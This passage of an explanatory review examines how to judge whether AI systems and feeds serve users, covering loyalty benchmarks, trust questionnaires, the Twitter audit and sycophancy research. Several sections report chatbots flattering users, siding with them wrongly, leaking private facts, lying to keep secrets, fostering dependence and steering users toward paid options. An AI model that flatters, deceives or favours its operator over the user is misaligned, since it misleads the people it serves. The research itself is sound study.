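A random feed still depends on what is in the catalogue. If 60% of a site's videos are about football, a random feed will be 60% football, and people who grow to like what they see will drift towards football. If the operator then buys the rights to another league, its users' "natural" preferences will change, even though the users themselves are the same. It would also be hard to check the baseline against real behaviour, because few people would put up with a random feed for long.

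Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but gives too much weight to what a person wanted on the day they signed up. Someone who joined at 14 should have different tastes at 24, and a user who came from a rival platform may already have preferences shaped by that platform. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and do not want a system that tries to keep people the same.

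As an alternative, Farquhar and colleagues suggest writing down a rule for how preferences usually develop. In their simulation, the rule made each user's preference for their favourite type of article slightly stronger at every step. For real people, finding the right rule is most of the problem an operator has to solve.

People get their tastes from parents, friends, schools and advertisements, so nobody has preferences free of influence. Calling some preferences natural means deciding which influences were fair. Farquhar and colleagues concede that choosing which parts of a person to protect is an ethical decision. The baselines seem more useful for flagging possible problems than as targets. A large gap between the preferences of a feed's users and those of people on a random feed would give the operator a reason to investigate, but closing the gap would not show that the feed was good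 for anyone.

### A procedure for loyal design

Lawyers have long had to decide what is good for somebody else, and they usually do it by looking at the role that person occupies. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn this approach into six steps for designing or auditing a system whose operator owes fiduciary duties. For a chatbot that advises people on retirement savings, the steps might go as follows:

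1. **Context.** The designer establishes that the chatbot gives investment advice, and finds out which rules and purposes come with that.
2. **Identification.** She identifies the beneficiaries, who are the savers and not the bank's advertisers.
3. **Assessment.** She works out what is in the savers' interests, using their behaviour, their stated preferences, measures of well-being, or a legal standard.
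4. **Aggregation.** She decides how to combine the interests of savers who want different things. Impartiality allows unequal treatment, as long as it doesn't come from favouritism or the operator's self-interest.
5. **Loyalty.** She makes sure that the design does not conflict with those interests, and adds specific rules, such as a rule that the chatbot must disclose commissions.
6. **Care.** She guards against foreseeable errors, to the standard of a prudent professional in the field.

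The procedure produces no score, and Benthall and Shekman say that following it will never guarantee compliance with the law. Its main advantage is that the designer has to decide whom the system serves before choosing what to optimise, whereas the other conditions mostly take that decision for granted.

The third step is still the hardest. Behaviour is misleading when people act against their own interests, and stated preferences depend on the wording of the question. Strategic users may also misrepresent themselves. Benthall and Shekman therefore advise against assessing interests through continuous learning while the system is in use. This advice would rule out much of what recommenders now do.

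They also imagine a social media company, Zmeta, on trial because its service is addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that it acted in good faith, since engagement is a sign of interest. A court could respond with a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being. Under that rule, relying on engagement would be negligent and breach the duty of care, although Kleinberg and colleagues present it as an honest mistake.

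Legal standards can make the third step easier by ignoring differences between people. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, trustees should invest according to modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman note that a trustee may have no duty to avoid companies that a saver objects to for political reasons. A chatbot could therefore pass all six steps and still overrule a wish the saver had held for years.

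### Loyalty as control of information

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that doesn't leak information an opponent could exploit and that bases its decisions on evidence the user has authorised. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget to the other side while negotiating a rental. In another, it changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements.

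To measure leakage, the researchers give each private fact i a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3 for how damaging it would be. They then score how much of it an opponent could recover from the agent's reply, with sᵢ between 0 and 1. Total leakage is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

and the reply earns a reward of U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the user's task.

Suppose a renter has three private facts: her maximum budget (weight 3), her deadline for moving out (2) and her dislike of her present flat (1). If a reply reveals the budget completely and a third of the deadline, L is (3 + 0.66)/6, or 0.61. A reply that leaks this much but does the whole task scores about 0.70, while one that leaks nothing but does two-thirds of the task scores 0.67. The formula can therefore rank a reply with quite serious leaks above one with none if it does more of the task. An operator that wanted to penalise leaks more heavily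 would have to raise the weight of 0.5.

For manipulation, the reward is −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F. D is 1 if the agent makes the decision that the clean evidence supports and 0 otherwise, and F measures how well that evidence supports the agent's stated reasons. A correct decision therefore earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most −0.5.

The benchmark contains 10,298 cases, including bargaining, complaints and financial advice. The researchers used most of them to train three small models by reinforcement learning. For the leakage cases, a second model played the opponent and tried to reconstruct the private facts from each reply. The table gives results on the test cases as percentages.

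| Model | Leakage | Progress on task | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 66 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 65 | 84 |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B, before and after training | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |

The training clearly works on these cases, and the models did not improve by refusing to help. When the researchers tested two models against an opponent they had not trained with, both kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage. Training on mathematics did not produce a comparable gain in loyalty. The decision results are less impressive for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, because it got 73% right without training when the researchers prompted it to reason about loyalty.

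An agent could also protect secrets by lying. Huang and colleagues looked for this in samples of 500 replies per model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. They left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals.

The most important omission is the operator. The model has a user, an agent and an opponent, and the pressure on the agent comes from outside. A savings chatbot could keep every secret, ignore every fake endorsement and still favour Fund B because its operator had trained it to. The definition covers something like a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, but not the rule against conflicts of interest. Huang and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, Loyal Agent Evals, which tests conflicts between an agent's incentives and the user's interests.

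### Trust as checking less

*Trust or Check?* (March 2026) treats trust as reduced monitoring, rather than defining what a system owes its users. Researchers can observe monitoring directly, for example by recording how often people verify a chatbot's answers.

In the paper's evolutionary model, users and developers meet repeatedly and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some users always adopt the technology, some never do, and some check every round and stop using it if they find it unsafe. A trusting user checks until she has seen three safe rounds in a row, and after that only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, she checks about 4.75 times instead of 10.

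With the paper's main numbers, a safe system is worth 4 per round to a user. If a check costs 0.5 and the developer is safe, a user who always checks gets 3.5 per round, a trusting user about 3.76, and a user who never checks 4. Each user therefore does best to leave the checking to others. A developer earns 4 per round from adoption and pays 0.5 to make its system safe. If the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1, a developer whose users never check earns 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. If its users do check, being unsafe earns it only 0.39 per round, because they leave after the first round.

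In one simulation with this small fine, developers came to behave safely when checking cost little. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1 most developers came to behave unsafely and users stopped using the technology. If users stop checking, developers continue to behave safely only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. *Trust or Check?* concludes that regulators should keep the cost of monitoring low as well as punish unsafe behaviour.

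This is good advice, but checking less is an unreliable sign of trust. A user who never reads an app's privacy reports may trust the company, or she may have given up because the reports are 80 pages long. The definition also doesn't distinguish trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours could tell the time from his daily walk without checking a clock, but that was reliance rather than trust. The model also assumes that a check reveals the truth, yet Schwab's clients could have checked their portfolios every day without learning what the cash was costing them.

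### The conditions compared

Each of these conditions permits something that many users would object to.

| Condition | What it takes as the user's interest | Data it needs | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | None in the designer's goal, which is accuracy | Correctly labelled examples and the cost of changing each feature | Making deserving people pay for a correct decision |
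| Performative stability | None | New data after each deployment | Changing people until the predictions come true |
| Reflective value instead of engagement | What she values on reflection, minus the cost of her time | Evidence of value besides session length | Harmful content that she wants on reflection |
| Penalty on preference change | Satisfying her current, initial and random-feed preferences | Past interactions and a model of how people choose | Feeding a harmful taste she already had |
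| No incentive to change the user | Freedom from deliberate influence | A causal model of her preferences and a baseline | Harmful change as a side effect |
| Fiduciary procedure | Her best interests in a particular role | Behaviour, surveys, well-being measures or a legal standard | Overruling unusual wishes |
| Control of information | Keeping her secrets and deciding on authorised evidence | Test cases with known private facts and correct decisions | A conflict of interest on the operator's side |
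| Reduced monitoring | The benefit of a safe system, minus the cost of checking | How often users check, and the size of the penalties | Counting people who have given up as trusting |

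## Asking users whether a system serves their interests

An operator could ask users whether its system serves their interests, instead of inferring this from clicks and viewing time. Political scientists and psychologists have asked similar questions about governments, colleagues and machines for decades, and the answers depend heavily on how one asks.

### How a judgement becomes a number

Researchers begin with a construct, the thing they want to measure, such as perceived trustworthiness. They write questions about it, turn the answers into numbers, and check whether the questionnaire is reliable and valid. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, and a valid one measures the intended construct. A questionnaire about shoe sizes, for example, would be highly reliable but not a valid measure of trust.

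Faulkner cites a review by Nannestad, who complained that empirical work on trust rarely starts from a clear idea of what trust is, and instead treats it as whatever the survey questions happen to measure.

The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k questions whose answers vary equally, and r is the average correlation between them, then

α = k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r).

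Five questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.83, and ten such questions have an alpha of 0.91. An operator could therefore get an excellent alpha by asking "Do you trust this app?" in ten slightly different ways, without learning whether users had their interests in mind when they answered.

One way to check validity is factor analysis, which groups questions by how similarly people answer them. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) applied it to a questionnaire about what affects software developers' trust in generative AI. The questionnaire's designers had assumed five groups of questions, but the answers fitted four better. Researchers also check whether scores correlate with things they should predict, such as behaviour.

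### Trusting the government to do what is right

In surveys about trust in government, Americans are usually asked how much of the time they think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The question doesn't specify what the government is being trusted to do, so one person may think of taxes and another of a war. Scores can then fall because the news has changed which issue people think of, even if nobody has changed their mind about either.

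The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, defines trust as a belief that someone will act consistently with one's "expectation of positive behaviour". Its latest survey asked people in 33 member countries how much they trusted their national government, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% chose 6 or more, 43% chose 4 or less, and 15% chose 5. If the survey had offered only "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust", as the EU's Eurobarometer does, the people who chose 5 would have had to pick one of them. The share who trust their government could then have been anywhere from 40% to 55%, even though people's opinions were the same.

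Asking the same question in each country at least makes the answers easier to compare. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government when asked the same question, which would rank the country 31st out of 39.

The OECD also asks about particular situations. In the 2025 survey, 52% thought a public agency would probably use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, and 51% thought public institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency. Only 32% thought the government would probably refuse a corporation that wanted a policy harmful to society. The corporation question is the closest of the three to a measure of loyalty. An operator that asked its users only the equivalent of the emergency question could easily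 miss doubts about its loyalty.

### Who is trusted to do what

*Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness* (Bauer, 2014) argues that survey questions should name all three parts of "A trusts B to do X". When Bauer asked people in Germany about trust, one replied, "Trust? With regard to what?" Bauer also criticises the common question of whether "most people can be trusted", because respondents picture different people when answering.

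Bauer defines trust as A's estimate of the probability that B will behave as A prefers, and trustworthiness as the actual probability. Both run from 0 to 1, so researchers can measure them separately and compare them. For example, they could ask people how likely a stranger is to return a lost wallet, then find out what share of lost wallets are returned.

The same comparison would work for a ride-matching app. Suppose riders estimate, on average, a 90% chance that the app quotes them the same fare as anyone else for the same trip. Testers then request identical trips at the same moment from many accounts and find that the fares match only 60% of the time. Riders would be overestimating the app's trustworthiness on fares by 30 percentage points. Researchers could not calculate this gap from a rating of 4.2 out of 5 for "I trust this app".

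Specific questions also seem to predict behaviour better. In a trust game, one player decides whether to send money to another, who can return some of it or keep it all. Bauer cites experiments in which the first player's estimate of the chance of getting money back was strongly related to the decision to send it. There is mixed evidence that the "most people" question predicts such decisions.

Bauer refers to A's preferences rather than interests, on the grounds that we feel betrayed by someone who lies to us for our own good. This makes the questions easier to write, but a user may prefer a feed that is bad for her. The definition also covers physical objects, including cars and dice, so a high probability may only show reliance. A question that measures trust in an operator has to be about behaviour that involves taking the user's interests into account.

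Faulkner considers some trust to include the thought that the other party ought to do what they are trusted to do. A probability also leaves this out, so a survey has to ask users separately what they think the company owes them.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) divided trustworthiness into three components, which many later questionnaires use. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit to yourself. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

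For example, the operator of a chatbot that advises people on their savings has ability if it can build one that gives accurate information about funds, and integrity if it keeps promises such as disclosing every commission. It could have both and still steer savers towards the fund that pays it most, as long as it said so. Benevolence would prevent this, so it comes closest to what people mean when they say that a system serves their interests.

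Benevolence doesn't always go with good service. Hardin's mechanic serves the customer well without needing to be benevolent. The aunt with the scented candles means well but still gives the wrong present. An operator that wants to know whether users feel well served should therefore ask about results as well as intentions.

It is also unclear whether people distinguish benevolence from integrity when they judge software. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item Trust in AI Scale based on competence, benevolence and integrity. Answers about benevolence and integrity had an estimated correlation of 0.966, so the researchers merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". Both subscales were highly reliable, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.95. Perhaps people see benevolence and integrity in software as one trait, or perhaps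 they had too little information to judge each separately and gave the AI the same general rating for both.

### Scales for automation and AI

Many questionnaires about trust in machines concern only whether the machine works. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used ten items adapted from Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, including "I can easily predict the system's behavior based on my interactions" and "The system demonstrates competence in the tasks it was designed for." None of the ten concerns the user's interests, so the woman whose video feed keeps her up until 2 a.m. could agree with both quoted items. Körber's full questionnaire has a short section on the developers' intentions, including whether they take the user's well-being seriously, but the adapted version leaves it out.

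Adapting a questionnaire can also produce items that make little sense. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reworded a trust-in-automation scale to refer to explanations instead of systems. "This explanation is reliable" still makes sense, but participants also had to rate "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation", even though explanations don't make decisions. This scale too is mainly about reliability, apart from a few items about misleading or obscure explanations.

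Newer scales for generative AI add questions about care and closeness. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, started with 72 items, 63 of them from existing questionnaires and nine from interviews and group discussions. They tried these on 1,546 adults in China and the United States, cut the list to 22, and tested the shorter version on another 1,426. The answers fell into four groups, each with an alpha above 0.8:

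- **Competence trust**, with items such as "The AI is reliable"
- **Affective trust**, with items such as "AI is my close friend"
- **Benevolence and integrity**, with items such as "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen"
- **Perceived risk**, with items such as "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner"

The four-part structure fitted the second sample well and held in both countries. However, people with the same underlying level of trust answered some items differently depending on which country they lived in, so the countries' raw averages are not strictly comparable.

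Only the competence items are purely about how well the AI works. The item closest to "serves my interests" is "My needs and desires are very important to AI", which turned out to belong with affective trust, as did the item about close friends. A well-informed user may disagree with it because she doubts that anything is important to a chatbot, even if the chatbot serves her well. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend may agree even though its operator is exploiting her, and none of the 22 items mentions the operator.

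Sun and colleagues also found that people with higher total trust scores tended to use generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44) and to feel more addicted to it (0.38). They count these results as evidence that the scale is valid, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict how people use AI. However, an operator trying to raise the score might do so by making its chatbot more addictive.

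*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a three-part trust scale, tested on 479 people. A three-part model fitted the answers substantially better than a one-part model. The instrumental part covers performance, and the relational part includes the item "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health." The third part, transparency-grounded trust, has items such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Such items seem to measure what people want from AI rather than how much they trust it. Someone who deeply distrusts chatbots could agree more strongly than someone who already trusts them completely and so has no reason to agree.

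All these studies check whether the questions fit together and whether the scores correlate with the same people's other answers, but none compares people's judgements with how well a system actually serves them. There is also little agreement on which scale to use. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, three papers measured trust or trustworthiness with rating scales, and each used a different scale.

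### Questions inside products

Operators usually ask much shorter questions. Facebook, for example, has asked people whether a post was worth their time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, call such questions item-level surveys and distinguish them from controls such as a "Show less" button. At a workshop they describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict the survey answers and use the predictions in ranking.

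The predictions are necessary because people answer surveys about very few of the posts they see. If a user says that three cooking videos were worth her time and one prank video wasn't, the model uses her answers and other people's to estimate what she would have said about thousands of other videos. These are estimates of her answers, which are themselves only her opinions of the videos.

In-product questions are specific, since the user has just seen the post and knows what she is judging. Her answer is also closer to her interests than a click is, because she has to stop and think. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter (now X) shows how much the difference between answers and clicks can matter.

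### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while hiding the page so that they couldn't see which tweets it had selected. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. They then showed participants all the tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Scoring "Yes" as 1, "Indifferent" as 0 and "No" as −1 gives the following averages.

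| | Chosen by the algorithm | Newest from accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Political tweets | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked its choices only slightly better than a plain list of new tweets, and they liked its political choices less. The political difference is statistically clear but not large, equivalent to changing about five answers in every hundred from "Yes" to "Indifferent".

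The algorithm's effect on mood was larger. The political tweets it selected expressed much more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). Across all tweets, its selections also made readers feel somewhat worse about people on the other political side.

The chronological list is a useful comparison because participants had chosen whom to follow. If the algorithm merely found more of what they wanted, its political tweets should have scored higher than those in the chronological list. They did not, which suggests that the algorithm responded to something else, though the study covers only ten tweets from each list at one point in time. The answers also don't establish what was good for the participants. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by these answers, people saw less anger but also fewer tweets from the other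 political side.

### Who answers

Participants in the audit were younger and more likely to be Democrats than regular Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% in the survey). Milli and colleagues report that people agreed to take part 2,504 times, but only 1,730 usable responses remained after refusals, technical problems and failed attention checks. Some people were probably unwilling to install software that reads their Twitter page, and they may be less trusting than those who installed it.

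Participants received $10 for about half an hour. An app that interrupts people without paying them will get a lower response rate. Suppose 20% of users answer a question about whether the app serves their interests, and 70% of those say yes. That is 14% of all users. If everyone who ignored the question would have said no, the true figure is 14%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 94%. The operator can narrow this range only by assuming something about the people who didn't answer, or by persuading more of them to answer.

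Questions inside an app also never reach people who have stopped using it. If 300 of a ride-matching app's 1,000 riders leave because of inflated fares, and 560 of the remaining 700 say the app serves them well, the operator will report 80%, but the figure is 56% if those who left are counted as dissatisfied. The operator's score might even rise as it drives unhappy riders away.

### What they are answering about

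Wording can decide what a question measures. "Do you trust this app?" may refer to the software, the company, or the drivers it finds. "Does this app care about you?" invites people to treat the app as a person, while "How satisfied are you with our recommendations?" suggests that they ought to be at least somewhat satisfied.

Answers also depend on the period the question covers. The woman with the video feed may sincerely say at one in the morning that she is enjoying herself, and at seven that she regrets the whole evening. A question about the past week would make her weigh the enjoyment against the regret, but she might mostly remember last night. Bauer adds that researchers should distinguish judgements about past behaviour from expectations about the future. A rider can be satisfied with every trip so far and still expect the app's new owner to raise fares.

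Judging one item is also different from judging a system. Each video might be worth three minutes of the woman's time, even if watching forty of them is not worth the sleep she loses. Users' answers about individual items also cannot show what the system left out. A birdwatcher who sees only football and pop videos may rate the pop videos highly, but nobody will ask her whether she wanted videos about birds.

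Governments face a similar gap between satisfaction and trust. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), 68% of people who had recently used administrative services were satisfied with them, compared with the 40% who trusted their national government. Trust in the national government was only slightly related to people's views of these everyday dealings. It was much more strongly related to their views of how the government makes difficult decisions, including whether it uses good evidence and, according to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), whether it balances the interests of present and future generations. Similarly, a rider may be pleased with every ride but distrust what the company does with her location history.

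### A specimen questionnaire

The following questionnaire for users of a video feed is an untested illustration. The app would ask question 1 right after a randomly chosen video. An outside research firm would email the other questions at midday, including to people who had recently deleted the app.

| | Question | Answer | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was this video worth your time? | Yes, no, not sure | Satisfaction with one item |
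| 2 | Thinking about the last seven days you used the app, was the total time you spent on it too much, too little or about right? | One of the three | Satisfaction with the system |
| 3 | Of the next ten videos the app might show you, how many would you expect to enjoy? | 0 to 10 | Perceived ability |
| 4 | The company says it does not sell viewing histories. How likely is it that this is true? | 0% to 100% | Perceived integrity |
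| 5 | Suppose one video would be better for you and another would earn the company more. How likely is the company to have set up the app to show you the first? | 0% to 100% | Trust, and in particular perceived benevolence |
| 6 | In that situation, should the company put your interests first? | Yes, no, not sure | What the user thinks the company owes her |
| 7 | In those seven days, did you skip or like any video mainly to change what the app would show you later? | Yes, no, can't remember | Strategic behaviour |
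| 8 | How hard would it be for you to do without this app? | 0 to 10 | Dependence on the operator |
| 9 | Overall, how well does this app serve your interests? | 0 to 10 | Perceived trustworthiness |

The research firm shouldn't combine the answers into a single trust score, because they measure different things. High marks on question 3 and low marks on question 5 would suggest that people rely on the app to entertain them but don't trust the company. A good result on question 1 and a bad one on question 2 would suggest the problem of the forty videos.

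The operator can check some answers against facts. Auditors can find out whether the operator sells viewing histories, which shows whether the answers to question 4 are too high or too low. Question 5 is harder to check, because someone would first have to decide which video was better for the user.

Question 6 helps to interpret question 5. Suppose two users both put the chance that the company would favour them at 20%. One thinks the company has no duty to put her first and treats the feed like a shop window. The other thinks it does, so she expects the company to wrong her. She may keep using the app anyway if her answer to question 8 shows that she can't easily do without it.

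## When users' judgements and users' interests come apart

Users can answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong about whether a system serves their interests. They may not know what they lose by using the system, or they may enjoy something that harms them. An operator that relies on their answers needs to know when to expect such mistakes.

### Three chatbots and a saver

A measure of how well a system serves someone might use her satisfaction at the time, her judgement on reflection, or an outside standard of welfare such as her health or wealth. These often give the same result, but all three can differ.

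Suppose a woman has $10,000 to invest for 20 years and asks three chatbots for advice. The first tells her that her plan to buy shares in four companies she likes is brilliant. The second recommends a fund that avoids arms manufacturers, because she has objected to the arms trade since she was a student. The third recommends a cheaper fund that holds a little of everything. She rates each chatbot out of 10 that evening, and again a year later, after reading a good deal about investing. The last column shows what her money would grow to under each chatbot's advice, at invented returns of 3%, 5% and 6% a year.

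| Advice | Rating that evening | Rating a year later | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own plan is brilliant | 9 | 3 | $18,100 |
| The fund without arms manufacturers | 7 | 8 | $26,500 |
| The cheaper, broader fund | 5 | 6 | $32,100 |

Each measure ranks a different chatbot first. The flattering one ranks first only until she learns more about investing, so few people would defend that evening's rating. Choosing between the other two measures is harder, because she may know that her principles will cost her about $5,500 and think the money well spent. In that case, the outside standard seems too narrow.

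### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

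When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. This comparison counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, typically 885 out of 3,027. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or to blame them.

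In the live chats, participants who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants did, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where flattered participants felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

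Yet people preferred the flattering chatbot. After the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The morality questions covered, among other things, whether the chatbot was truthful and had goodwill. Flattery therefore raised scores on something close to benevolence, the part of perceived trustworthiness that should reflect whether a system serves its users.

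Participants did not seem to notice the bias either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the flattering chatbot as after talking to the critical one.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being condemned. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a participant with nothing to apologise for may have been right to prefer the chatbot that agreed. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because Reddit's readers had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong. Their judgement is still an opinion,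 though Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other judges.

### After several weeks

The effects of regular use may not show up in a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, users of a flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose among chatbot styles, a majority chose the flattering one, because it made them feel understood and not because they thought its advice was better.

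In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth instead of flattery. They made five versions of one language model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also showed more attachment. They were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended and, unlike the gap in engagement, this difference grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and this pattern was more common with the warm versions (roughly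 one extra case for every 23 users).

The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing, so the trial is not evidence of direct harm by these measures. But it shows that people can find one chatbot more appealing than another for a month, and become more attached to it, without gaining any additional lasting benefit.

### Conversations that users rated highly

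Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their colleagues looked for similar problems in real use. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), calls a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads her to make value judgements that are not really her own, or leads her to act against her values. They could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her has severe potential to distort her beliefs.

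Claude itself classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

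Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations above average. Presumably they did not know the beliefs were false.

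The evidence has several weaknesses. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be representative. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The classifier was within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels. Still, if users had disliked these conversations at the time, the ratings ought to have been lower.

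Operators often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, and used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. This model was therefore less of a problem than one might expect from the raw ratings, but it did little to prevent disempowering answers.

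### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that its test users had liked, but it had to start withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI did not work out how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

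The update also passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

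Users had helped to cause the problem, but they also helped to reveal it within days, perhaps because many people find constant praise irritating once they notice it. Their feedback over the following weekend was one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. If the flattery had been subtler, the update might have lasted longer.

### A sponsor that users cannot see

Users are less likely to notice a paid recommendation than flattery, which is visible in the conversation. Suppose a travel chatbot can recommend either of two equally pleasant hotels, at $110 and $140 a night, and the more expensive one pays the operator. A user who stays at the expensive hotel enjoys her weekend and rates the chatbot 9 out of 10, as she would have done at the cheaper one. She really is satisfied, but she has spent an extra $30 a night, and comparing ratings would not reveal the loss.

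Researchers could measure the steering by sending the chatbot the same 1,000 requests with and without the payment. If it recommended the expensive hotel 600 times with the payment and 200 times without, the payment would account for 400 extra recommendations. The researchers would have to ask guests separately whether they suspected anything, because whether people notice the steering can depend on how clumsily the chatbot does it, not just how often.

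Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were poor at spotting a chatbot that favoured them, but this may be weak evidence about hotel booking. People have a motive to believe flattery, whereas a suspicious traveller can check prices on another site.

Erickson suggests that chatbots disclose such conflicts at the top of a message. Grok, for example, could warn users who ask about Elon Musk that its ownership makes it unlikely to be neutral. Erickson acknowledges that critics might ask whether such warnings would undermine trust. In the short run they probably would. An operator that disclosed the hotel's payment could easily get worse ratings than one that hid it, even if both recommended the same hotels.

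### Underrating good advice

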